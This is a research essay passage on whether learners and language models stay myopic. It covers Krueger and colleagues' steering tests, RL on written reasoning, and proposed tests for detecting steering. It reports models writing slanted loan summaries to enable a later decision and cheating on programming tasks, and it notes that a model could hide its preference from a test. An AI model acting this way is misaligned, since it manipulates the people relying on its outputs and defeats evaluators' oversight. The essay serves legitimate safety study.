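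In their prediction test, a learner forecasts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of zero. The best honest forecast is zero for both. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest forecasts have an expected squared error of 2 per step. A learner that always forecasts zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second lowers this to about 1.25, all of it from the second number.

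Their other test is a game that an agent plays against its own past. The reward depends on its present action and on what it did in the previous round:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the present round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. The learning algorithm is set to count only the present reward, so a myopic agent should defect.

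Simple gradient-based learners almost always passed both tests. They often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, even though each learner's objective stayed the same. This method trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner that has made its own future easier scores better at the next comparison, so its behavior spreads through the population.

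A myopic form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, also failed in three of five runs, without any population. Q-learning estimates each action's value from past rewards. If the agent's previous action were random, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent tends to repeat itself, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −0.5. Its estimate for cooperating can then be at least as high as its estimate for defecting, and in the failed runs the agents cooperated 80 to 90% of the time.

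Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another, largely prevented these failures. This did not work well in a simulation of news recommendations, where showing people a story made them more interested in similar ones. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions sooner, but also changed the users' interests faster and further.

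For a base model, the results suggest looking at every process that selects between models, as well as the loss. Choosing between versions by their loss on human text doesn't reward steering, but choosing by how users respond could. Carlsmith expects selection by researchers to be much weaker than gradient descent, which makes hundreds of thousands of small adjustments in a single training run, while researchers may compare only a few versions.

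### Reinforcement learning on written reasoning

Once developers train a model by reinforcement learning on its own reasoning, the argument for consequence-blindness no longer applies. Each token the model writes becomes part of what it reads next, and the reward depends on where the reasoning ends up. In its simplest form, training changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\sum_i\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right]$$

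where the model has written the tokens $x_i$ itself and $R$ is the reward for the whole answer.

Suppose 10% of human solutions to a problem begin by checking a special case. Solutions that begin this way are right 80% of the time, and the others 40%. Next-token training teaches the model to begin with the check 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises this figure because the check leads to more correct answers, so the model learns to choose words for their effects.

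In the loan experiment, a language model learned to do this in a way that nobody wanted. A slanted summary received no reward by itself, but the model learned to write one because the summary made a later decision possible.

Such an incentive doesn't always have this result. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat on programming tasks very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for ways to cheat. A model may fail to learn a cheat just because it rarely tries one.

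Reinforcement learning still has a limited horizon if the reward depends only on the current answer, because it trains a model to optimize, at most, for what happens before the reward arrives. The horizon grows with the length of the task, and what the model learns may also affect its behavior outside the training task. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks then misbehaved in unrelated tests. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports cheating without such severe effects, so the spread is not inevitable.

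Developers can limit the change by penalising the model for moving away from the base model. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the base model's probability for an answer $x$, $r(x)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

If an answer with a base probability of 10% and a reward of 1 competes with one that has no reward, its probability rises to 45% when $\beta$ is 0.5 and to almost 100% when $\beta$ is 0.1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites work by Korbak and colleagues that interprets this shift as a predictor updating on evidence. On that view, the model is still a predictor, but it now predicts text that would get a high reward.

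However, the formula describes only the model's outputs, and an agent that wanted the reward could produce the same outputs. Real models also depart from the formula, often by settling on one rewarded answer and no longer producing others that are just as good.

### Testing the model itself

If the objective can't guarantee myopia, developers need evidence about the trained model, such as results from a test for steering. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes adapting Krueger and colleagues' game to language models. Researchers could explain the game in a prompt, or train the model on it with rewards for the present round only. If the model still cooperated after that training, that would be a serious warning sign.

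The proposal reports no results. One reader objected that a model that cooperates may be predicting a character who plans ahead, so the test can't show whether the model itself cares about the next round. The reply suggested making the test very different from anything in the training text, for instance by using an invented language, so that the model would have no familiar character to imitate.

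A test for base models could use texts where one opening leads to an easy continuation and the other to a hard one. Researchers would tell the model either that the text is a fixed record or that its own output will become the text, and measure how much this changes the probability of the easy opening:

$$\Delta=\log p(\text{easy}\mid\text{own output})-\log p(\text{easy}\mid\text{fixed record})$$

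A positive $\Delta$ could arise without steering, since AI-written text may begin that way more often. To check this, the researchers would swap the easy and hard continuations between the two openings. If the model favored the opening with the easy continuation in both versions, steering would be a much more likely explanation. A model that understood the purpose of the test could still hide the preference, which is a reason to test early versions as well as the finished one.

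The other kind of evidence would come from inside the model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends looking for what deception requires, such as long-term goals and an understanding of the model's own situation. In 2023, janus knew of no way to verify that a model's internal computation was myopic. Researchers have since traced how a planned rhyme or noun changes the words before it, which shows what one plan does in one text. To establish myopia, they would have to show what the plans are for, and that plans with other purposes don't appear in situations they haven't examined.

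Researchers could test their methods for detecting steering by deliberately training some networks to steer, mixing them with ordinary ones and asking a separate team to pick them out. If the team failed, finding no sign of steering in a real model would be only weak evidence that it doesn't steer. Success would be more encouraging, although a network that had learned to steer by accident might do so in a way that is harder to recognise.
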